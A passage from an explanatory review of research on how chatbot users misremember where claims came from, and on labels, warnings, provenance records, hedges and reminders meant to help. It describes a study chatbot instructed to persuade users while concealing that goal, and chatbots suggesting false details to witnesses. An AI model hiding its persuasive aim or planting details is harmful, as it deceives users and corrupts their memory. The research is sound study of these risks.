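| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 3.0 times |

Users had a strong but brief influence on chatbots, whose influence on users was weaker but lasted longer. A model that left out chatbots' influence on users fitted the data significantly worse. The largest accumulated influence was that of chatbots' earlier messages on their later ones.

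That last result bears most directly on double counting. If a chatbot's earlier messages make it more likely to endorse the same idea again, its tenth agreement in a conversation should not count as separate evidence. A user who treats each agreement as an independent opinion will become far too confident, even if they have forgotten nothing.

The study adds much less to the argument about forgotten sources. Many of the delusions were about the chatbot itself, such as the belief that it was sentient, so these users are very unlikely to have forgotten what they were talking to. The modeled influence also fades within a few turns, not over weeks. The researchers coded what users wrote, which may differ from what they believed.

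The logs are also not enough to establish that the chatbots caused the delusions. The model tests whether one party's messages help to predict the other's, and something outside the chat, such as a worsening illness, could affect both parties' messages. The 19 people studied had been through severe episodes, so the results may not apply to someone who asks about a painkiller twice in a month.

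## Labels, warnings and records that could preserve the source

The woman with the blood pressure tablets can act on news about a chatbot's errors only if she can tell which of her beliefs came from the chatbot. Designers could help her at three points. A label or warning could draw her attention to the source while she reads the answer. A stored record could let her look up the source later. A question or warning when she recalls the claim could prompt her to consider its source before she relies on it.

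A label, warning or record might help people remember who made a claim without changing whether they believe it, or make them believe it less without helping them remember its source. Most experiments on these designs measured belief, so they provide little evidence about source memory.

### A warning before the answer

Many chatbots display a short notice that they make mistakes. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) compared such a notice with stronger measures in two experiments with 1,223 American adults. In the first, most participants read a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone. ChatGPT had written it, but some readers saw a human author's name above it and others saw ChatGPT's. A control group read an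 article about a radio host.

Some of those who saw ChatGPT's name first read a passage explaining why AI-written text can be biased or false. Psychologists call such an advance warning an inoculation. Others saw ChatGPT's standard disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." After a one-minute word puzzle, everyone rated their agreement with seven statements about trickle-down economics and their trust in AI-generated information.

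The second experiment used a new article with invented experts and statistics. This time, some readers received a correction, which psychologists call debunking, after the article. It reported that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of the theory. Other readers received an inoculation before the article, either alone or with the correction afterwards.

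The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more each group agreed with the article's position than the control group did. The figures are calculated from the researchers' test statistics, assuming groups of equal size.

| What readers received | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Article with a human author's name | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Article with ChatGPT's name | 0.64 | 0.85 |
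| ChatGPT's name and the disclaimer | 0.58 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT's name and the inoculation | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| ChatGPT's name and the correction | Not tested | 0.48 |
| ChatGPT's name, the inoculation and the correction | Not tested | 0.20 |

The disclaimer had no significant effect on trust or agreement. The inoculation lowered general trust in AI by about 0.4 standard deviations in both experiments, but did not significantly reduce agreement with the article in either. The correction reduced agreement by 0.36 standard deviations. Readers who received both the inoculation and the correction were the only ones who did not agree significantly more than the control group. The remaining gap of 0.20 could be due to chance, but the article may still have influenced them slightly.

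Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers became more suspicious of AI but did not know enough economics to find the flaws in the article. A reader may know that chatbots invent experts and still not be able to tell whether a particular professor exists. The woman has the same difficulty with a warning about her painkiller. A general notice about chatbots does not help her assess it, though a pharmacist could check it.

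The inoculation may have had a small effect that the experiments were likely to miss. In the second experiment, it reduced agreement by 0.25 standard deviations, but with about 100 people in each group, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 or more. Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* describes a review of several studies in which advance information reduced the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. In *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation*, a study with 400 participants, a warning reduced belief in a misleading AI-written article about sunscreen. The warning worked better when it included an educational activity, but the article kept some influence with or without the activity.

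Distrust of AI can also make people reject accurate answers. Spearing and colleagues cite studies in which people judged headlines less accurate when a label said they were AI-generated, whether or not the headlines were true. Their own experiments included no accurate article about the economic theory, so they could not measure this effect. Prompting users to judge whether each claim is true can weaken the later effect of repetition, and it might do less damage because it does not single out AI.

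These experiments tested readers of an article, not chatbot users, and measured their beliefs minutes later. They did not test whether a warning helps people remember a week later that an AI wrote what they read.

### Learning about the source too late

People often read AI-written text before they learn where it came from. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) tested whether this timing matters, using human sources. In the study, 435 people in Britain read a news report about a waterworks that had shut down because of dead fish in a river. The report quoted a man who blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping toxic waste, and later another man who said there was no evidence against the company.

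Participants learned that each man was either a journalist who had reported accurately in the past or a blogger who had spread false information. Half read this description just before the man's statement. The others read it only after reading the statement and answering nine questions about what had happened at the waterworks. About 45 minutes later, everyone rated their agreement with the accusation and with related claims, such as that the company should take responsibility.

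When participants knew the sources in advance, they agreed with an accusation about 0.8 standard deviations more if it came from a journalist than if it came from a blogger. A denial reduced their agreement by about 0.7 standard deviations more if it came from a journalist. The researchers report these effects as partial eta squared values of .14 and .12, which measure the share of variation in the ratings that each source explains after excluding variation explained by the other factors. When participants learned the sources afterwards, neither source's credibility had a detectable effect on their agreement.

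Hey and colleagues explain that people build an understanding of an event as they read, and do not spontaneously revise it when they learn who was speaking. Before participants learned anything about the accuser, they treated his claim much as other participants treated the journalist's. If the same is true of AI text, an employee who reads an unlabelled report and then learns that a chatbot wrote it may keep using its claims. But the nine questions made participants think through what the accusation implied, so people who only skim a text might find it easier to change their minds.

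Information about a source can still help after people have read a claim. In *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024) gave 292 Americans short news stories containing false claims. In one, a researcher recommended a drug for menopause symptoms, and a gynaecologist then revealed that the drug's manufacturer had funded the researcher. Accusations like this made readers rely less on the false claims. A correction alone worked better, and a correction combined with an accusation worked best.

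Differences between the two studies could explain their conflicting results. The accusations came straight after the claims and included a reason to doubt them and an instruction to disregard them. The test followed within minutes, whereas Hey and colleagues waited 45 minutes so that any temporary influence of the late descriptions would fade. A small "AI-generated" tag below a text gives no reason to doubt any particular claim, so it is more like the late descriptions than the accusations.

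Both studies showed that information about a source can change what people believe. Neither tested whether participants later remembered who had made each claim.

### Disclosing what a chatbot is trying to do

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr compared this kind of disclosure with disclosure of a chatbot's purpose. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The researchers had instructed it to persuade people with facts and evidence and to conceal that it was trying to persuade them.

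A third of participants saw no notice. Another third saw a label before the chat and a banner during it, both identifying the content as AI-generated. The rest saw the same label with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no notice, by 13.1 among those who saw only the AI label, and by 6.3 among those who saw both the label and the instructions. After adjusting for the policy topic, the researchers estimated that the label and instructions together reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with no notice (d = 0.25, confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2 points). The label alone changed persuasion by no more than 3.7 points in either direction, which fits the finding by Gallegos and colleagues that such labels barely reduce the influence of written messages.

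People had noticed the label, since 97.8% of those who saw only the label correctly recalled it. But nearly everyone who saw no notice also knew that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of them falsely remembered seeing a label. They probably inferred that there had been a label from what they knew about the chat. Researchers who ask people whether they noticed a label should therefore also ask people who never saw one, or they may count some false memories as correct ones.

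The disclosure about purpose changed participants' attitudes and made them argue against the chatbot more. According to the source monitoring framework, that extra mental work might later help them tell their own thoughts from the chatbot's, but the study measured everything in one session and did not test this.

People who saw the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. The reported results do not separate accurate arguments from inaccurate ones, so these people may have discounted accurate arguments too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the effect might weaken as people get used to such notices, and that an operator could lie about its purpose. Such disclosure would also do little to help the woman, because her chatbot had no instructions to persuade her.

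### Records of who wrote what

Labels and warnings can help only if people notice the source and remember it. A provenance record is a stored log or marking that shows which content came from the user and which from the AI. People can check it instead of relying on memory, much as they look up phone numbers in a contact list.

Hoque, Shelton and colleagues (2023), in *The HaLLMark Effect*, describe a record of this kind for writers. HaLLMark is a text editor with a panel for using OpenAI's GPT-4, and it works as follows:

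1. The program stores each prompt and GPT-4's reply together on a card.
2. If the writer pastes part of a reply into the document, the program highlights it in orange and links it to the card.
3. If the writer then rewrites some of that text, the program removes the highlighting from the rewritten part and counts it as the writer's own.
4. The writer can mark any passage in green to show that the AI influenced it.

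A pie chart shows what share of the text is orange, green or unmarked, and a timeline shows when the writer used GPT-4. Clicking a highlighted passage shows the prompt that produced it.

Hoque and colleagues had 13 creative writers spend 20 minutes on a story with HaLLMark and 20 minutes on another with an ordinary editor and chat panel. On average, unaltered AI text made up 3.5% of the stories written with HaLLMark and 13.7% of the others. The writers sent GPT-4 about as many prompts in both cases. The ordinary version also listed the prompts and replies, so HaLLMark's highlighting and statistics probably caused the difference.

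The experiment showed that a visible record can change how people use AI, at least in a small group. In interviews, writers also reported a greater sense of control. But Hoque and colleagues did not test whether the writers could later remember which passages came from GPT-4. Zindulka and colleagues point out that memory is not among the reasons given for HaLLMark's design. People who rely on a record might even pay less attention to sources.

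Other tools mark ideas or topics instead of exact wording. Zindulka and colleagues describe idea maps with colour-coded entries. *Souffleur* (2026) presents a phone app for spoken conversations with an AI agent. The app shows the person's words in one colour and the agent's in another. It also groups the conversation into topics and shows whether each came mostly from the person, mostly from the agent or from both. Its designers cite research on source confusion as a reason for the colours, but citing that research isn't evidence that the colours reduce confusion.

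### What a record can miss

HaLLMark's highlighting disappears when a writer puts an AI's idea into their own words, which is when Zindulka and colleagues found the most mistakes about where an idea came from. If the volunteer with the repair café did this, HaLLMark would count the text as his unless he marked it in green.

A writer would have to mark a passage as influenced by AI while he still remembered where the idea came from. In an experiment by Hoque and colleagues, writers marked only 3% of their text this way. The researchers also tried to detect AI-influenced passages automatically by comparing rewritten text with GPT-4's replies, but the results were too unreliable to use.

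Writers may therefore have taken just as many ideas from AI, even though the share of AI text was lower. One writer said the highlighting had encouraged them to modify the machine's text. People are more likely to later claim someone else's idea as their own if they have improved it, so a tool that encourages rewriting could make source memory worse while lowering the measured share of AI text. A better record would keep the link to the original reply after the writer changed the words.

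Records have other drawbacks. Some writers thought HaLLMark could make people nervous about how readers and publishers would judge their use of AI. *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools* (2024) notes that HaLLMark sends every prompt to GPT-4's servers, which raises privacy concerns about sensitive material. A lasting record of someone's questions about medicines could reveal much about their health.

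People can also alter a record or switch it off. HaLLMark lets writers edit their records because its designers did not intend the tool to enforce rules. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) describes departments that turned off tools showing which reports AI had written.

Even a complete record helps only people who consult it. A student filling in a disclosure form has a reason to check one, which is why Zindulka recommends in the University of Bayreuth's announcement that people document the process from the start. The woman has no reason to check a record when her friend mentions a headache, because she does not suspect that her warning came from a chatbot.

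### Asking people where a memory came from

A well-designed question can help people make better use of the source memory they still have. In Lindsay and Johnson's experiment with the office picture, people stopped saying they had seen objects they had only read about when they had to choose whether each one had been in the picture, the text, both or neither.

People can answer "Did you see a stapler?" from familiarity alone. To choose between the picture and the text, they have to search their memory for details, such as the stapler's colour or a phrase that mentioned it. The answer "both" also matters because it lets them say they read about the stapler without denying that they saw it.

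An insurer could use this method with the driver whose chatbot drafted her statement. For each important detail, a form could ask whether she saw it, read it in the chatbot's draft, did both or did neither, and let her answer "I don't know". This might stop her from reporting that the other car braked sharply just because the sentence seems familiar.

But asking people where a statement came from cannot restore a source they have forgotten. People still made many mistakes when Zindulka and colleagues, or Speckmann and Unkelbach, asked them directly about sources.

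The method probably works best when the possible sources leave different traces in memory, as a picture and a written description do. A person's own idea and a chatbot's idea that the person has explained may leave similar traces. No experiment seems to have tested Lindsay and Johnson's four answers after a conversation with a chatbot.

### Warning people after they have read something false

A warning can also help when people are about to answer questions from memory. Neuroscience News' *Warning Witnesses of the Possibility of Misinformation Helps Protect Their Memory Accuracy* describes an experiment in which warning people about possible misinformation protected their memory of an event. When warned participants answered correctly, brain regions associated with learning the real details were more active, and regions associated with learning the misleading details less active. The researchers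 concluded that warnings affect how people reconstruct an event as they recall it.

This is evidence that a warning can improve memory for an event even after people have read false details about it. The warning probably helps them keep the two sources apart, but an accurate answer about the event does not show that they remember where the false detail came from. In Lindsay's 1990 experiment, some people who had been told that an account was wrong still reported having seen details from it.

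Warnings can also make people reject true information. The Reboot Foundation describes research on this "tainted truth" effect, in which people who received a warning rejected misinformation but also remembered fewer facts than a control group. Misleading warnings made people reject accurate information from the discredited source. If the driver's insurer warned her that the chatbot's draft might contain errors, she might remove correct details she had given the chatbot herself. A warning that pointed to the doubtful sentence would carry less of this risk, but someone would have to find that sentence first.

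### Checking an AI-written police report

Police reports are a practical test of these methods, because officers already use AI to write them. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes Draft One, a program that transcribes body camera audio and drafts a report for the officer to edit and approve. Hundreds of American police departments use it. When an Australian officer tested it on a past case, it wrote that someone had threatened a woman's life, although she said on the recording that there had been no threats.

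The officer caught that error by checking the footage. Spearing and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of check protects memory. They had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-written report that was either accurate or contained false details. Some participants looked for errors in the report, and some watched body-camera footage. Everyone then took memory tests and gave their impressions of the incident.

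The false details made people's memory of the incident less accurate and changed their impressions of it, especially among those who identified strongly with the police. In the journal abstract, the researchers call the two safeguards "largely effective". In a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) call the protection partial, so some of the report's influence probably remained.

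These results concern people's memory for the incident and their impressions of it, not their memory for which document contained each detail. The safeguards could have worked without improving source memory, because someone who spots an error while reading may never accept it, and footage shows the correct detail again. Both methods require something to check the report against, and the driver has that only if she kept her notes or had a camera in her car.

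Footage does not always protect people from being misled by a false report. In *Believing is Seeing*, Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017) had participants watch body-camera footage, read an officer's misleading report, or do both. According to Discover, false reports could lead people to remember the footage showing things it had not.

Footage can also change what witnesses report from their own memory. The University of Sydney (2020) describes an experiment in which 97 students wore cameras while watching a simulated theft in virtual reality. After seeing the recording a week later, one student removed every detail about a drug deal from their statement. The researchers suggest that officers should give an initial statement before watching the footage when it is important to know how they experienced the event. The driver could likewise write and save her own account before opening the chatbot,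 so she could later check whether the sharp braking came from her or from the draft.

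## What a chatbot could say or do differently

A chatbot can also tell the user, as it answers, that it isn't sure about a particular claim. *Unavoidable Social Contagion of False Memory From Robots to Humans* (Huang, Cheng and Rajaram, 2023) tested whether this kind of warning protects memory. In two experiments with a total of 120 people, a social robot occasionally gave participants a wrong word before they took a recognition test. Of these wrong words, 77% became false memories. Some of these errors might have happened anyway, because people also falsely recognise words that nobody has suggested.

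The robot sometimes warned participants that it had doubts. A single warning did not reduce false memories. Frequent warnings about specific words made participants more cautious overall, but they still falsely remembered those words. Caution alone doesn't help people tell real words from false ones, because a more cautious person may reject both.

A hedged answer has the same weakness, because it still contains the claim. If the woman with the blood pressure tablets reads that her painkiller "might" interfere with them, she may later remember the interference but forget that it was uncertain. Huang and colleagues recommend that chatbots leave out uncertain information or, failing that, warn about it often. Their results support leaving it out more strongly than warning about it. A chatbot with no good evidence could reply, "I don't know whether this painkiller affects your tablets. A pharmacist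 can check." She would then have no false claim to remember, but she would also miss a warning that might have been right.

### What happens to a hedge over time

The robot experiments used single words, but hedged statements can have a similar effect. In four studies in *When the Unlikely Becomes Likely* (Stanley, Yang and Marsh, 2019), people read statements with qualifiers such as "improbable" or "impossible". Two days later, they rated these statements as truer than new ones. Three further studies suggested that this did not depend on whether people remembered the qualifiers. The results fit the fluency explanation of the illusory truth effect.

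This conflicts with the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, in which cues that a statement was false made people rate it as less true than new statements. The delay may explain the difference, if a qualifier loses its influence before the statement stops being familiar.

In six experiments described in *In Case of Doubt for the Speculation?*, participants read news headlines that presented an explanation for an event as either fact or speculation. Both versions increased belief in the explanation by the same amount, but people were more likely to misremember facts as speculation than speculation as fact. A chatbot that hedges constantly might therefore lead people to remember its reliable statements as doubtful, without making them believe its guesses any less.

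Hedges also tend to disappear when people pass information on. Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, had people listen to economic forecasts and retell them in voice messages. Other people then listened to either the originals or the retellings. Retelling removed 34% of the information about what a forecast predicted, but 91% about how reliable it was. The people retelling the forecasts could still report their reliability when asked, but it didn't come to mind while they were speaking. So even if the woman remembers that the chatbot was unsure, her friend may never hear about it.

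### Hedges and immediate decisions

Hedges have more influence while people are deciding whether to accept an answer than afterwards. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". Hedging helps only if the chatbot is unsure about the answers it is likely to get wrong.

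*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this with 210 people in Britain. Participants read conversations in which a person told an AI which puzzle pieces to place. The participants then judged whether to accept the AI's latest move. The table shows the results for those who could not see the AI's board.

| AI's message | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
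|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, plus hedges on some wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, plus hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

In the third row, the researchers knew which moves were wrong and added hedges to about half of them. A real chatbot doesn't have this knowledge. When the hedges were based on the AI's own uncertainty estimate, people rejected many more correct moves and accepted more wrong ones than when the researchers placed the hedges. Describing the piece helped without hedging, because people could compare the description with the instruction.

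More detail about an AI's uncertainty isn't necessarily better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gave 192 people AI answers to difficult medical questions. Half the answers were wrong. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. Showing a separate uncertainty score for each step of the AI's reasoning made them less likely to check other sources. No version reliably improved their accuracy.

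None of these studies of immediate decisions tested what people remembered later. Hedges also concern how much to believe a claim, so a user could remember a hedge and still forget who made the claim. Five other behaviours might help users remember the source. No experiment seems to have tested them, so the predictions rest mainly on the cues people use to work out where a memory came from.

### Asking for the user's view first

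Before answering the woman's question, the chatbot could write, "Do you think it's safe to take them together? It's fine to say you don't know." If she says yes and the chatbot disagrees, she may later remember changing her mind. If she says she doesn't know, she may remember that too, and realise she must have learned the answer from somebody else. But if she guesses correctly, the question could backfire, because she would have a real memory of thinking of the answer herself.

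Asking first would also give people a chance to notice what they don't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without access to AI declined to answer 36% of the time. People who could ask an AI for advice declined much less often, although they were just as free to do so.

A chatbot could make people commit to an answer before they see its own, which researchers call cognitive forcing. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), this reduces overreliance in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do, but three interventions of this general kind failed in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The AI can also still influence people who answer first. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts who first made their own estimates moved about halfway towards the AI's.

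The closest memory experiments, which did not involve AI, are in *The Potential Benefits of Truth Checking as a Learning Activity* (Arcos, Hausman and Storm, 2023). Some people guessed whether statements were true before finding out, while others were simply told. Guessing improved learning in only one of three experiments. It also took significantly longer and made people more likely to think false information was true. This is a serious drawback if a chatbot asks users to guess the answer to a question about medicines, because a wrong guess could stay with them after the chatbot has corrected it.

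### Naming the outside source within the claim

Many chatbots put links to their sources after a sentence or at the end of an answer. A chatbot could instead name the source in the sentence itself, as in "According to the leaflet that came with your tablets, this painkiller can make them work less well." The woman would then have to read about the leaflet to follow the sentence, and might picture it, which would give her more to remember than a numbered link does.

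A specific source should also be easier to recall than a general remark about reliability. In a large collection of everyday conversations, Graeber and colleagues found that expressions of reliability were about 40% more similar in meaning to each other than the claims were. They suggest that this similarity makes the expressions interfere with each other in memory. A chatbot could add "I'm fairly confident" to almost any answer, but few of the woman's chats will mention this leaflet.

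Existing studies of sources in AI answers measured trust and reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people relied less on wrong AI answers when the answers listed sources. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support an answer.

When a chatbot names the leaflet as its source, the woman may later remember the leaflet but forget that she never read it. If the chatbot misreported the leaflet, she would then trust the mistake as if it came from the manufacturer. The chatbot could reduce this risk by mentioning its own role: "I found this in the leaflet, but I may have misread it, so please check the section on other medicines." Researchers could test these versions by showing people the same claims with the source named in the sentence, given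 in a link, or named along with the chatbot's role. A week later, they would ask where each claim originally came from and who had passed it on.

### Keeping "you said" apart from "I suggested"

After a long planning session, a chatbot often summarises the result as a single plan. The volunteer with the fundraiser might read that "the event will be a repair café with a corner for children's bicycles", which doesn't show who thought of what. If he rereads the summary before the committee meeting, it may be all he remembers of the conversation.

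A better summary would be, "You set the budget and chose the school hall. I suggested a repair café. You added the bicycle corner." This separates the chatbot's idea from his improvement, which matters because people who improve an idea are more likely to later claim it as their own. This wording would help only if he noticed and remembered it, and some ideas have no clear owner. If he mentioned a broken toaster and the chatbot then suggested a repair café, the idea came partly from both of them.

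The chatbot could also get the labels wrong. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested whether AI assistants distinguish proposals a user accepted from those the user ignored. In one example, an assistant offers to decline future sales pitches. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it if the user agreed to the offer, and ask first if the user never responded.

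The researchers tested four language models with several ways of storing past conversations. No combination handled both versions of a case correctly more than 23% of the time. In further tests with two personal assistants, stored proposals could come to look like the user's own instructions. For the volunteer, a similar error would turn "I suggested a repair café" into "You wanted a repair café", and he might believe it.

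When the researchers recorded in the text of each proposal whether the user had accepted it, one model's score rose from 9% to 34% and another's from 7% to 41%, but a third model's stayed near zero. These scores measure what the assistants did, and the study did not test users' memories.

### Asking open questions about past events

The driver's chatbot could ask, "What do you remember about the moments before the collision? It's fine to leave gaps." If it instead asked whether the other car had braked sharply, she might later mistake that detail for something she saw, as people did with details from the misleading chatbots. An open question doesn't suggest details, so her account is more likely to come from her own memory.

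In the study by Zhou and colleagues, instructing GPT-4 to ask open questions did not improve people's memory for the robbery video, though it may have helped them judge their own memories. The guided group also judged the intruder less harshly, averaging 10.0 on a scale from 3 to 21, compared with 8.2 in the group that used ordinary GPT-4. With only 28 participants and so many comparisons, this difference could be due to chance.

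The interviews suggest ways ordinary GPT-4 might mislead a witness. It asked one participant whether an accomplice had been acting as a lookout, which introduced a person who may not have existed. Participants noticed the error when it described sounds, because the video was silent. They were less certain about plausible errors, such as the colour of someone's clothes, and tended to blame their own memory.

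Open questions can cause problems too. One participant in the guided group first wrote that a person had possibly fallen, then changed this to a person in black trousers after the chatbot asked for details. They may have remembered the trousers or guessed in order to have an answer. Another participant took the chatbot's failure to correct them as a sign that they were right, although the chatbot had never seen the video. The chatbot should therefore accept "I don't remember" without asking again, and explain that it can't check what happened. The statement might then be shorter, and an insurer might want more detail than the driver can honestly give.

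### Reminding users of an earlier chat

A month after her first chat, the woman might write that her painkiller and tablets don't mix, and ask what to take instead. A chatbot with access to her earlier conversations could reply, "You asked me about this on 3 March, and I told you they shouldn't be taken together. If that's how you learned it, my agreeing now isn't a second opinion."

The date and her original question could help her recall the occasion. The reminder would come when she needs it, without her having to look anything up. It could also stop her from counting the same answer twice. In the forecast experiments, Graeber and colleagues found that an on-screen reminder to mention both the prediction and its reliability removed the difference in how much of each people passed on. But those people had heard the forecast only minutes earlier, so the reminder may have worked because they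 still remembered both.

The reply says "if" because the woman may have heard the same warning from her doctor, and a chatbot that confidently named itself as the source could create a new misattribution. The reminder also repeats the original claim, which could make a wrong claim seem truer. Some users would not want a company to keep their medical questions for this purpose, and many would find frequent reminders annoying.

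The chatbot might also retrieve the wrong information. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) tested a memory system for AI assistants on simulated messages. When the system did not link new facts to the older ones they replaced, 70.3% of the prompts it prepared for the assistant contained an outdated fact. Linking them removed this error, but 12.1% of the prompts still contained a fact about someone else with the same first name. The researchers deliberately included many changed facts and shared names, so these errors should be rarer in everyday use. But a similar error could lead a chatbot to remind the woman of its original warning and leave out a later correction.

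### Can a language model tell who said what?

Reminders and labelled summaries both require the chatbot to distinguish the user's statements from its own. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted a human memory task to test this ability in six openly available models from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama families. Sometimes a model was given a pair of words and repeated the second. At other times, it was given one word and supplied the second. The researchers then asked the model whether the second word had come from outside or from itself.

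When asked within the same short task, every model correctly identified all of its own words. Accuracy for the researchers' words varied, and one small model scored 48% in one version of the task, about what it would get by guessing.

In a second experiment, the models completed 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. Everything took place in one conversation, so the earlier messages were part of its history. The table shows the models' average accuracy.

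| Feedback on answers | Model's own words | Researchers' words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 76.3% |
| After each answer | 56.7% | 56.5% |

Without feedback, the models tended to attribute words to the researchers, including about 62% of the words they had produced themselves. This bias explained most of their apparent skill at recognising the researchers' words. Averaged over both kinds of word, they were right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, was a clear exception and could distinguish the sources fairly well. Feedback did not help every model, and one small model began to give reversed answers. The models' confidence did not predict which answers were right.

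In the woman's case, the chatbot's most likely error would be to treat its own earlier warning as something she had told it, which is the opposite of what the reminder is for.

The results may not apply to the best current chatbots, which are much more capable than these models. The task also used single words instead of whole claims. And the researchers kept the software's default limit on how much text a model could read, so some models may have lost the start of the longer conversations.

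*Mine or Yours?* (2026) also suggests that chatbots should not rely on a model's impression of who said what. In one test, researchers linked one model's internal memory directly to another's and asked the receiving model whether it contained another participant's memory. The answer was yes 96.1% of the time when the linked memory came from another participant, and 93.9% of the time when it was a copy of the model's own.

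Chat software can avoid much of this problem because it can store each message with a label showing who wrote it. When reminding the woman of an earlier answer, a program could search the log, check the label and show her the original message with its date. The model would still have to recognise that two differently worded claims mean the same thing, and Chen and colleagues found that assistants often made mistakes even with the full conversation history. But if the reminder includes the original message, the woman can compare the two herself.
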